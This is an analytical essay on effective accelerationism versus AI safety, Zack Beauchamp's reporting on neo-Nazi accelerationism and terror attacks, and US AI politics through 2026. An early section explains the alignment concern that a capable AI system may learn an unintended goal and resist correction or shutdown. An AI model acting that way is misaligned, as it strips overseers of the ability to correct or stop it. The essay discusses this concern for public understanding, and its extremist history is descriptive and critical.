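# Zack Beauchamp on effective accelerationism and AI safety as a political divide

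## Effective accelerationism, AI safety and how they became opponents

Zack Beauchamp is a senior correspondent at the American news site Vox, where he covers challenges to democracy, right-wing populism and the world of ideas, according to his biography at Munk Debates. His beat overlaps with the dispute over artificial intelligence because some investors who want to build AI without restraint have also adopted ideas from the American right and later supported its candidates.

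Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible and with little or no regulation. Their chief opponents work in AI safety, which is research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Accelerationism on its own refers to an older family of ideas, found on both the left and the right, that capitalism, technology or social breakdown should be sped up.

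### What AI safety advocates fear and ask for

Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot directly write in the goal a system should have. A system may learn a goal that matches its designers' intention during training but departs from it later. If such a system is very capable, it may resist correction, because it cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off or alters it. Alignment is researchers' term for the work of preventing this. The argument does not depend on the machine being conscious or hating anyone, which matters for the accelerationists' reply.

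AI safety was a small field for years. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay on e/acc's rise, traces the field to the rationalists, an internet community devoted to clear reasoning, and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which turned to AI risk in 2005. Wealthy founders supported the work much as financiers support the arts. The worry became public after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also called for audits and certification, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside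 pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose a pause, and its signatories continued to develop AI.

The fear has not faded since. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, describes Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon said that almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI sees a decent chance that their systems could kill everybody by the end of the decade. This is one departing employee's account of what colleagues believe, and Merchant, a critic of the industry, flatly rejects the prediction.

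AI safety drew much of its money and many of its recruits from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its early adherents gave mostly to global health. Some then argued that if the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even slightly reducing the chance of extinction would do more good than almost any other use of donations. On this reasoning, Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became a leading funder of AI safety, and in 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours steered graduates into the field. Opponents could therefore treat EA and AI safety as the same thing, although many people who worry about AI have never belonged to EA.

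Effective accelerationists called AI safety advocates "doomers" and "decels". Studio Dirt's glossary of this circle's slang defines a doomer as someone who thinks that advances in AI will bring a tragic end to humanity, and a decel as someone who wants to slow technology or growth. Both words are usually hostile, and "doomer" blurs the difference between expecting a catastrophe and thinking it likely enough to guard against.

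### The founding of e/acc

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded the AI hardware company Extropic (Fortune, 2023). His main collaborator used the pseudonym Bayeslord.

In a Twitter audio conversation with Marc Andreessen in early 2023, the two described how effective accelerationism began. A rough transcript is available as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They had been talking at three or four in the morning with five or ten listeners, sometimes twenty, and they bonded over mocking EA and AI safety. The name was meant to troll effective altruists. Bayeslord added that the founders kept their principles short because they did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, and that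 the vagueness left critics less to attack.

Bayeslord also gave a more serious motive. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilisation. Bayeslord summarised its remedy as a world government with a global panopticon, and saw people with EA money, such as the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, gaining political influence at the same time. That summary is harsher than the paper, which argued that stabilising such a world would require far stronger policing and global governance, but left open whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Still, it is reasonable to worry about who would hold those powers, whether or not e/acc's claims about physics are right.

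The physics came in July 2022, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out a chain of reasoning from thermodynamics to deregulation:

1. Matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of that energy and dissipate it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of it.
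2. Life, evolution and intelligence are increasingly fast forms of the same process.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources towards the useful ones, is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Such a system adapts faster when it contains more variety. Regulation suppresses variety, so it slows the growth of civilisation.

They cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher for the fourth step. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns a population of types with shares pᵢ and fixed growth rates wᵢ, where w̄ is the average growth rate. Each share changes at the rate pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄), so the average rises at the rate Σpᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)², which is the variance of the growth rates. More variety does mean faster selection, but selection here increases the rate of copying, which can also be high for a strain of influenza. To get from fitness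 to human welfare, the argument also needs the economic premise that markets reward what is good for people.

The first step is weaker. The founders rely on the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the probability of a physical process with the probability of the same process running backwards. It does not rank possible futures by how much energy they use. Even a correct ranking would only describe what tends to happen, not show that anyone should help it happen. A reader made this objection in a comment on the notes, imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because death, too, is the will of the universe and returns nutrients to the soil.

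The remaining argument is about control, and it draws more on the economist Friedrich Hayek than on physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that regulators work from simple models of a chaotic system, that their information degrades as it moves up the hierarchy, and that if the people at the top are corrupt, no one below can correct them. In the audio conversation, Verdon compared American states, which tried different COVID policies and could learn from each other, with China, which relied on a single national policy. Earlier in the conversation, he had called slowing things down and seeking control the same goal. E/acc regards caution as the danger because it holds that a failed experiment does local harm, while a central authority that stops experiments does harm everywhere and is hard to remove. The safety advocate's answer is that the COVID comparison assumes mistakes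 a society can survive and learn from, and losing control over AI might not be one of them.

The founders also disagreed with their opponents about what would count as a good outcome. The notes express no particular loyalty to biological life, and Verdon called himself a post-humanist who expected intelligence to move into other materials as it spread to the stars. Most people in AI safety regard machines displacing humanity as the disaster to prevent. According to The New Atlantis, however, Bayeslord insisted that e/acc valued alignment work as "reliability engineering" and only wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose.

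People with no connection to AI also put "e/acc" in their profiles, which The New Atlantis attributes to the public backlash against the technology industry after 2016. Inventors normally defend a new technology while outsiders worry about it. But with AI, leading engineers were asking for restrictions on their own work before it had done demonstrable harm, and e/acc let their colleagues feel proud again.

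### Andreessen's manifesto

The movement's most powerful recruit was Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which he published on 16 October 2023, gave e/acc's ideas their widest audience and listed Beff Jezos and Bayeslord first among its "patron saints".

Andreessen's manifesto begins with growth, which he says can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, technology is the only lasting source. He also claims that markets direct technology better than planners do. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he says inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create. He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics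 and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI would have saved them is a form of murder.

This counts the lives a pause would lose but not those it might save. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Even if AI would end all of those deaths at once, a six-month pause would lead to 600,000 deaths. With a world population of about eight billion, the same pause would save more lives than that, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than roughly one in 13,000. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the danger exists and whether a pause would reduce it. Andreessen had already dismissed the danger in an essay that June, writing that AI "doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than a toaster will (quoted in Fortune, 2023). If he is right, a pause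 would do harm and almost no good. But a chess program pursues a win without being alive, and the fear about AI concerns what a system does, regardless of whether it feels anything. A better accelerationist reply is that a pause might not reduce the danger, because it might merely give less careful developers the lead.

Near its end, the manifesto lists enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas and not bad people. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" conducted under names that include existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management. The list also includes central planning, monopolies, regulatory capture and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) objected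 that this dismisses everything between two extremes, since risk management can shape a technology without stopping it. Meyer also doubted that anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. In practice, the list put researchers worried about extinction, content moderators and environmental planners on the same side of the argument, though they had little in common before.

Andreessen called all this "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and wrote that its adherents were not necessarily left-wing or right-wing, although some were one or the other. The claim had some basis in 2023. An informal Twitter poll of effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, according to The New Atlantis. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, protested that he was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc was nonpartisan. In Xenogothic's *Effective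 Accelerationism* (2023), a writer from the older accelerationist scene was amused by this protest, having always taken e/acc for a centrist version of accelerationism. The Free Market Futurist pointed to a right-wing tinge in the manifesto's praise of aggression, but also to a compromise with the welfare state.

As Meyer pointed out, a programme to keep the state out of a major industry is political, whichever party's voters like it. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a supporter, calls the movement radically libertarian. The manifesto's reading list includes the liberal economist Brad DeLong and Andy Warhol, but also Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who became an ally of Mussolini, and Nick Land, the British philosopher whose phrase "techno-capital machine" Andreessen borrows. Land's writing also fed neoreaction, a current of thought that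 rejects liberal democracy. Citing an author does not commit Andreessen to all of his views, and the manifesto praises liberal democracies, but the list does show why a journalist who follows antidemocratic ideas might take an interest in a venture capitalist's blog. The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein called the mood "reactionary futurism" that October and predicted that its contempt would turn people against growth.

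Andreessen's political shift has since made the claim of neutrality harder to believe. He had financed Barack Obama's campaign and voted for Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden, according to a host of Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, before he and other accelerationists backed Donald Trump.

### The OpenAI board, November 2023

When the manifesto appeared, the press was already describing the AI debate as a split between two camps. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) observed that debates about AI safety often divide those who want to pause or restrict development from optimists who oppose limits. A month later, a crisis at OpenAI seemed to fit this description. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman; within five days he had returned and most of the directors who removed him had left. The weekend of the dismissal,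 Fortune (2023) wrote of a land of accelerationists and doomers, with Andreessen all but saying "I told you so". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* notes that the episode also introduced the phrase "effective accelerationism" to people outside Silicon Valley.

The reading had some basis. Two of the directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and OpenAI's nonprofit board owed its duty to humanity, not investors. But in its announcement the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" and did not mention the speed of development. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a loss of trust, and expressly not to concerns about product safety or pace. OpenAI published only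 the summary, so it deserves some caution, but it agrees with the board's statement at the time.

Altman was also an odd champion for accelerationists. He had told the Senate that spring that OpenAI wanted to work with the government, and he had signed the statement on extinction. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, but many of them stood to profit from a planned sale of shares, so their revolt did not show which philosophy they favored. The contest between the camps better explains why outsiders cared so much about the firing than why it happened.

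### What the two camps share

Some critics think the two sides are closely related. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, recounts that in 2023 the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for seven overlapping philosophies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Another of the seven is extropianism, a techno-optimist current of the 1990s, and an e/acc supporter writing in Turing Church places e/acc in that tradition. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote on the same extropian mailing lists. Citation Needed describes both EA and e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer over the industry's old impulses. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, questions the underlying premise, arguing that mainstream discussion now treats AI's power to remake work, the economy and world politics as settled fact, which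 leaves the public only the choice of how to adapt.

The two camps do have a common ancestry, but that doesn't show whether their shared belief is true. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, and the expectation that they would do so now rests on more than faith. The camps also share less than the criticism supposes. Verdon and Yudkowsky both expected minds greater than human ones, but Andreessen, who compared AI to a toaster, denied that it would have a will of its own, which is what makes such minds frightening. People who agree that a technology is immensely powerful can still want opposite laws. Some want audits, licences and perhaps a halt, while others see those measures as the most likely route to tyranny or stagnation. Legislators have to choose between these positions whatever their origins.

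The criticism applies more strongly to the habit of counting only two sides. By Meyer's account, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw no positive use for generative AI because of the incentives of the companies behind it. Gebru dismissed e/acc as fanaticism and also rejected EA. Neither fits the label of accelerationist or doomer. Merchant is even harder to classify, because he is sure that AI will not exterminate humanity but thinks the fear that it might could help build a movement against the companies.

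## What Beauchamp has written about accelerationism, AI risk and regulation

Beauchamp has written at length about accelerationism among neo-Nazis, not software engineers. His main piece on it is a Vox explainer from November 2019, two and a half years before Beff Jezos announced e/acc. Searches found nothing by him on e/acc, "doomers", the likelihood of an AI catastrophe or how governments should regulate AI. He may have discussed these topics elsewhere, for instance in On the Right, the newsletter on American conservatism that Munk Debates lists among his work.

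Beauchamp's 2019 article predates e/acc, but it is relevant to the dispute over AI because two of the writers it discusses, Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin, also found readers among technology investors. His 2024 book, *The Reactionary Spirit*, is relevant because it offers a general explanation of why people turn against democracy, and some critics describe those same investors in similar terms.

### From Nick Land to Christchurch

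*Accelerationism* (Beauchamp, 2019) begins in the 1990s at the University of Warwick in England, where Land taught philosophy. Land thought that capitalism and technology had become a single, self-accelerating process that was dissolving the individual self. His group, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, was a circle of staff and graduate students who combined dense French theory with electronic music and an interest in the occult. Land told Beauchamp by email that the group had asked what "the process" promotes of its own accord and what resists it. The group split from the university in 1998 and later collapsed. Beauchamp calls this first accelerationism, in some ways, a celebration of the status quo.

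Accelerationism returned in the early 2010s in two opposed political forms. Left-wing academics asked how technology could help to build a society beyond capitalism. Land, who had moved to China and admired its government, developed the antidemocratic doctrine of neoreaction with Yarvin, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Land thought the egalitarian policies that the left calls progress were holding acceleration back, and he described neoreaction as "Accelerationism with a flat tire". This reasoning led him to his ideal state, a "gov-corp" that an authoritarian chief executive would run like a company.

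Beauchamp then explains how a theory about capitalism reached people who cared mainly about race. The neoreactionaries Land and Yarvin prized capitalism and blamed democracy, while the alt-right, a white nationalist movement that grew online in the mid-2010s, prized whiteness and blamed Jews and non-white people. Land wrote that the opportunity for a workable ethnic supremacist politics "disappears into a logical abyss". But both movements believed that genetics helps create human hierarchies, and they used the same websites. Beauchamp cites a 2018 investigation of posters on one alt-right site by the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks hate groups. Neoreaction had heavily influenced several of them, and one said it had planted many of the ideas that later opened him to Nazism. Because American racists had largely ignored Land before the two movements met, Beauchamp infers that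 they most likely picked up the word "accelerationism" through that contact.

They applied the word to a strategy with its own history. In the 1950s and 1960s George Lincoln Rockwell tried to turn the American Nazi Party into a legitimate political force. He achieved very little before a former member assassinated him in 1967. James Mason, who wrote a neo-Nazi newsletter called *Siege* in the 1980s, concluded that normal politics could never work. He admired the murders by Charles Manson's followers and wanted individuals to kill selected targets in ways the authorities would struggle to stop, until society collapsed and white people rose up. Mason remained obscure until 2017, when members of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division tracked him down and began promoting his work. That August the alt-right's rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, ended with a murder and a national backlash, and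 extremists who had hoped to win through elections began looking for another method.

Under this doctrine, almost anything that increases social tension is useful. Beauchamp found accelerationists who suggested distributing flyers for a racist rally alongside flyers for the counter-rally. One welcomed Bernie Sanders's rise because his welfare plans would supposedly bankrupt the government. But their preferred method was murder, and by late 2019 public reports had linked Atomwaffen to at least five killings, including that of Blaze Bernstein, a gay, Jewish 19-year-old student.

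The gunman who killed 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 titled a section of his manifesto "Destabilization and Accelerationism: tactics for victory". Heidi Beirich of the SPLC told Beauchamp that this carried the idea from a fairly closed group to the wider white supremacist movement. A man who attacked a synagogue in Poway, California, a month later wrote that he had used a gun so that the government would start confiscating firearms and provoke a civil war. This is the article's best evidence that accelerationism shaped an attack, because it explains the killer's choice of weapon. The man who murdered shoppers in El Paso that August praised the Christchurch manifesto, but Beauchamp saw little accelerationist influence in the man's own writing.

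Beauchamp argues that constant praise of violence in these online spaces raises the baseline risk that somebody will act. He does not claim that accelerationism caused these murders. He says the killers might have turned violent whatever they had read, and that neo-Nazis did not need accelerationism to become violent. Later events at least supported his concern about The Base, a neo-Nazi network he had named as wanting to turn online talk into real violence. SPLC's *'There Is No Political Solution'* (2020) records that the authorities arrested seven members of The Base in January 2020, three of them for conspiring to murder an antifascist couple in Georgia.

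### Did Land's philosophy lead to the violence?

People who study Land's philosophy disliked the article. A week after it appeared, Xenogothic's *I'm not even trying to be controversial here but accelerationism* (2019) called it another journalistic misreading of the kind people had been trying to correct for six years. Athwart's *Acceleration How?* objected more specifically that Beauchamp took right-wing thought as typical of accelerationism, and that people forget how useful the idea has been to the left. Its example is the *#Accelerate Manifesto* by Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, for whom Marx, along with Land, was the model accelerationist thinker. Beauchamp gave the left-wing version a single sentence. That is defensible in an article about terrorism, though a reader could conclude that accelerationism leads naturally to the far right.

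A more serious problem with the lineage is that the violent strategy is older than Land's philosophy. According to *Militant accelerationism*, an encyclopedia article, Joseph Tommasi was already advocating it in the 1970s through his National Socialist Liberation Front. After Tommasi's murder, his associate Mason carried on the ideas in *Siege*. Neo-Nazis began calling the strategy accelerationism only in the 2010s, and the article says only that the term "possibly" came in part from Land.

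Much of this is compatible with what Beauchamp reports, since he too traces the method to Mason and presents the route from Land as an inference. It fits less well with his article's subtitle, "How a techno-capitalist philosophy morphed into a justification for murder". His evidence shows that the word "accelerationism" and a general contempt for liberal democracy moved from one group to another, but not that Land's theory of capitalism turned into Mason's theory of terror, which predates Land's group. SPLC notes that in most scholarly contexts "accelerationism" refers to a movement separate from the white supremacist one.

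### What e/acc shares with this history

In May 2022, the month that Beff Jezos announced e/acc, a white supremacist murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. *The white supremacist strategy to destroy America* (2022) described the massacre as the product of accelerationism, meaning the neo-Nazi strategy. Someone who saw the word that month in the news and then on technology Twitter could easily have assumed the two uses were connected.

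The two movements' main aims are opposites. ISD's *Accelerationism* (2022), a briefing by a research institute that studies extremism, explains that violent accelerationists see violence as the main way to make society collapse. Effective accelerationists want the existing economy to grow faster, and a collapse would be the worst outcome for them because it would stop projects such as data centres from being built. Their founding notes contain no racial programme and no call for violence. Beauchamp's account of Atomwaffen and Christchurch is therefore not evidence against e/acc.

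E/acc owes something to Land. Both treat capitalism as a process with a direction of its own, which people can assist or obstruct but did not design. Andreessen's manifesto borrows from Land, and The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* reports that some people in Silicon Valley see him as an almost mythic figure. Their vocabulary is also similar. In the 2013 post that Beauchamp quotes, Land called the left's work an ever more perfect "decelerator", and effective accelerationists later called their opponents "decels". This could be coincidence, since any movement that favours speed will want a word for the people who slow it down.

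Land and Verdon, e/acc's founder, differ over who should rule. Land named Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as the politicians he admired, and wanted a state with a chief executive whom citizens could not vote out. Verdon cited China's COVID policy as a warning against central control. Land told Beauchamp that accelerationists had assumed acceleration tended towards decentralisation, which is close to Verdon's view. But Land also defended autocracy, whereas Verdon saw decentralisation as a reason to distrust concentrated power. Someone can accept e/acc's economics and reject neoreaction without contradiction.

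Beauchamp's article comes closest to the present dispute over AI in a short passage about money. He reported that a fund belonging to the investor Peter Thiel had backed Yarvin's start-up, Urbit, and that Yarvin had claimed in private emails to be "coaching Thiel". The coaching claim is Yarvin's own and flatters him. In 2019, Beauchamp wrote that neoreaction had no mainstream proponents. That became harder to defend once JD Vance, whose Senate campaign Thiel funded, cited Yarvin as a source of his ideas about firing civil servants and defying the Supreme Court. Vance became vice president in January 2025.

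### The reactionary spirit and the technology right

*The Reactionary Spirit* is about a much older conflict. WNYC's *Democracy's 'Shadow'* summarizes the book as an exploration of the resistance to democratic ideals that has always accompanied progress towards greater freedom. Beauchamp calls the impulse behind this resistance the reactionary spirit. When democracy threatens an existing social hierarchy, some people turn against democracy to save the hierarchy. He traces the modern backlash to the United States and also examines Hungary, Israel and India. The Realignment's *Zack Beauchamp*, a podcast interview about the book, covers the difference he sees between conservatism and reactionary thought. His definition suggests that people who want to preserve a hierarchy but accept losing an election over it are not reactionary.

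The following test of whether the idea fits the technology right is not Beauchamp's. The idea fits only if democracy, or the social equality that comes with it, has threatened the position of these investors and founders, and they have responded by rejecting democratic rule itself, which is a much bigger step than changing parties.

There is reasonable support for the first condition. The Stanford professor Adrian Daub, in Straight White American Jesus' *The Sunday Interview* (2026), denies that the technology industry as a whole has moved right. He sees a small class of billionaires, including Andreessen, Thiel and Elon Musk, reacting against social pressures after the pandemic and the accountability that the MeToo movement demanded. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) adds that these men believe they have superior judgement, a belief that brings huge rewards in venture capital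 but that society tends to punish in politics. If that is right, they resent equality because it gives their opinions no extra weight. Both accounts come from critics and depend on reading other people's motives, which is always uncertain.

The evidence for the second condition varies by person. Yarvin and Land meet it openly. Thiel came close in a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, where he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Andreessen's manifesto does not meet it, because it praises liberal democracies.

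The technology industry had given 70 to 80 percent of its political donations to Democrats since the turn of the millennium, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025). An essay in The Argument rejects a simpler explanation for why these donors left, which is that Democrats drove them away by retreating from market liberalism and greatly expanding antitrust enforcement under Joe Biden. On that view, the donors did what voters in a democracy are supposed to do when a party stops representing them. The essay disagrees partly because it treats the technology right as at odds with Trump's populism.

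Hanania's *Understanding the Tech Right* notes that Brian Armstrong stopped political activism inside his company, and that David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale joined Musk in supporting Ron DeSantis for president. Neither action threatens democracy. But Hanania also mentions Musk buying Twitter and promoting data on race and crime, which looks more like an interest in hierarchy than a complaint about antitrust law.

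In *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, N.S. Lyons describes Andreessen's manifesto as a hymn to technology, progress and boundless growth, which is an odd thing for a reactionary to write. A reader who reposted Lyons's essay drew from it a map with two axes, one from equality to hierarchy and the other from the past to the future. On this map, the technology right favours hierarchy and the future, a combination traditional conservatives may find alien. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* argues that conservatives begin from human limits, from bodies, families and places, and that this has always fitted poorly with Silicon Valley's taste for disruption.

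This shows that the technology right is not conservative, but it could still be reactionary, because Beauchamp's definition concerns hierarchy and democracy and does not require nostalgia. Someone who wants a chief executive to govern a city of the future could qualify. The word "existing" in the definition is harder to apply to Land. Beauchamp's reactionaries defend an order that democracy is taking away from them, whereas nobody has ever lived under Land's gov-corp. Thiel and Musk fit the original idea better than Land does because they are very rich and have a great deal to protect.

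Some members of the group may not care much about hierarchy. In an interview quoted in *Neither Left nor Right but Tech*, the investor Balaji Srinivasan said that his side was to the capitalist right of the Democrats but might soon be to the internationalist left of the Republicans. Someone who thinks this way is committed to technology and treats parties as temporary allies.

Even where the reactionary spirit fits, it leaves much unexplained. The UnPopulist's *Will the Deep Fracture Between Tech Oligarchs and White Working Class Nativists Split MAGA?* observes that Musk and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both have an affinity for social hierarchies but hate each other because they represent opposed interests. People who favor hierarchy can still disagree about which hierarchy should win and whether AI should be built quickly. Opposing AI regulation also doesn't make someone a reactionary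 in Beauchamp's sense. An investor who lobbies Congress against a safety law, even a good one, is using the democratic process. The term would apply if he lost and then concluded that voters should no longer have a say.

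## How the dispute over AI has divided the American left and right

Marc Andreessen and other prominent accelerationists now support Republicans, while AI safety grew partly out of effective altruism, whose members mostly lean left. But three disputes since 2025 fit poorly into a split between an accelerationist right and a pro-safety left.

### The attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. This is called preemption, because federal law overrides state law. Supporters argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Opponents replied that Congress had passed few AI rules of its own, so the moratorium would mostly block state laws without replacing them.

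Few people noticed the clause until the House had voted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had not known it was there and would have voted no because it violated states' rights. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opposition ranging from Bernie Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote that they supported Trump's vision of American AI dominance but could not accept losing the power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, complained that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from some uses of AI and would not meet again for two years.

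Senate Republicans could pass a budget bill without Democratic votes, so dissent in their own party decided the matter. Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first to demand that the clause be removed, and Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also rebelled. Ted Cruz, who wanted the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut it to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise failed after Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. She then joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1.

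That count exaggerates the agreement, since even Cruz voted to remove the clause he had championed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, told Woolf that everyone had realised by then that the clause lacked the votes. The rebellion of a few Republicans before the vote better shows how the party was divided.

The rebels had different reasons. Bannon objected to leaving "tech bros" unregulated for a decade. He and other populists were already fighting Elon Musk and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, over visas for skilled foreign workers, and AI added to that quarrel. Greene and the governors were defending the powers of states, and Paxton was concerned about children. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. His fear resembles the AI safety concern that machines will displace humanity,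 but it comes from religion rather than from an argument about the goals a system might learn.

Most of the others were not worried about losing control of AI, and several were enthusiastic about the technology. Paxton wanted Texas to keep regulation light. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House that May said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, but "responsibly". These conservatives shared with safety advocates an interest in letting states act. That was enough to defeat a bill but would be a weak basis for writing one, because a law on chatbots and children has little in common with a law on testing the most powerful models.

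Republican leaders soon revived preemption, looking for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill in late 2025, but again lacked the support. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, adds that White House staff put heavy pressure on state legislators who were considering laws the staff disliked. Both tools are weaker than a statute, because the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law, and legislators can resist the pressure.

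### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a later court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused on the 26th.

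Trump then called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk to the department. Governments normally reserve that label for suppliers through which an enemy might spy or commit sabotage. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

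The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco granted an injunction in March, and in August the same court ruled for the company. It found that Anthropic's products were no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the company lost its other case on 25 September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority in Washington that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk covered by a 2018 law on government purchasing.

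Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals judges did not divide by party, since Republican presidents appointed all three, including Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented.

Anthropic had a liberal reputation before the dispute. It had hired former Biden officials and had well-known links to effective altruism. Amodei had also argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium, and the company had endorsed a California law on advanced AI. In October 2025 Sacks accused it of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would favour it over smaller competitors. But Hawley, Greene and Huckabee Sanders had also opposed the moratorium without being called woke. The label seems to have had more to do with Anthropic's relations with the White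 House than with where its policies fall between left and right.

The two refusals are also hard to classify as left or right. Many conservatives dislike government surveillance, and one of effective accelerationism's founders had cited the danger of a global panopticon as a reason for starting the movement. Many people on the left would object to Anthropic selling to the military at all.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out, because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. That justifies buying from another supplier, but it does less to justify the designation, which also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

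### What the rival committees bought in 2026

By the congressional elections of November 2026, both sides of the AI dispute had super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, put total AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House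 and Senate seats.

The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the accelerationists' money may have helped defeat Bores without electing someone who shared their views.

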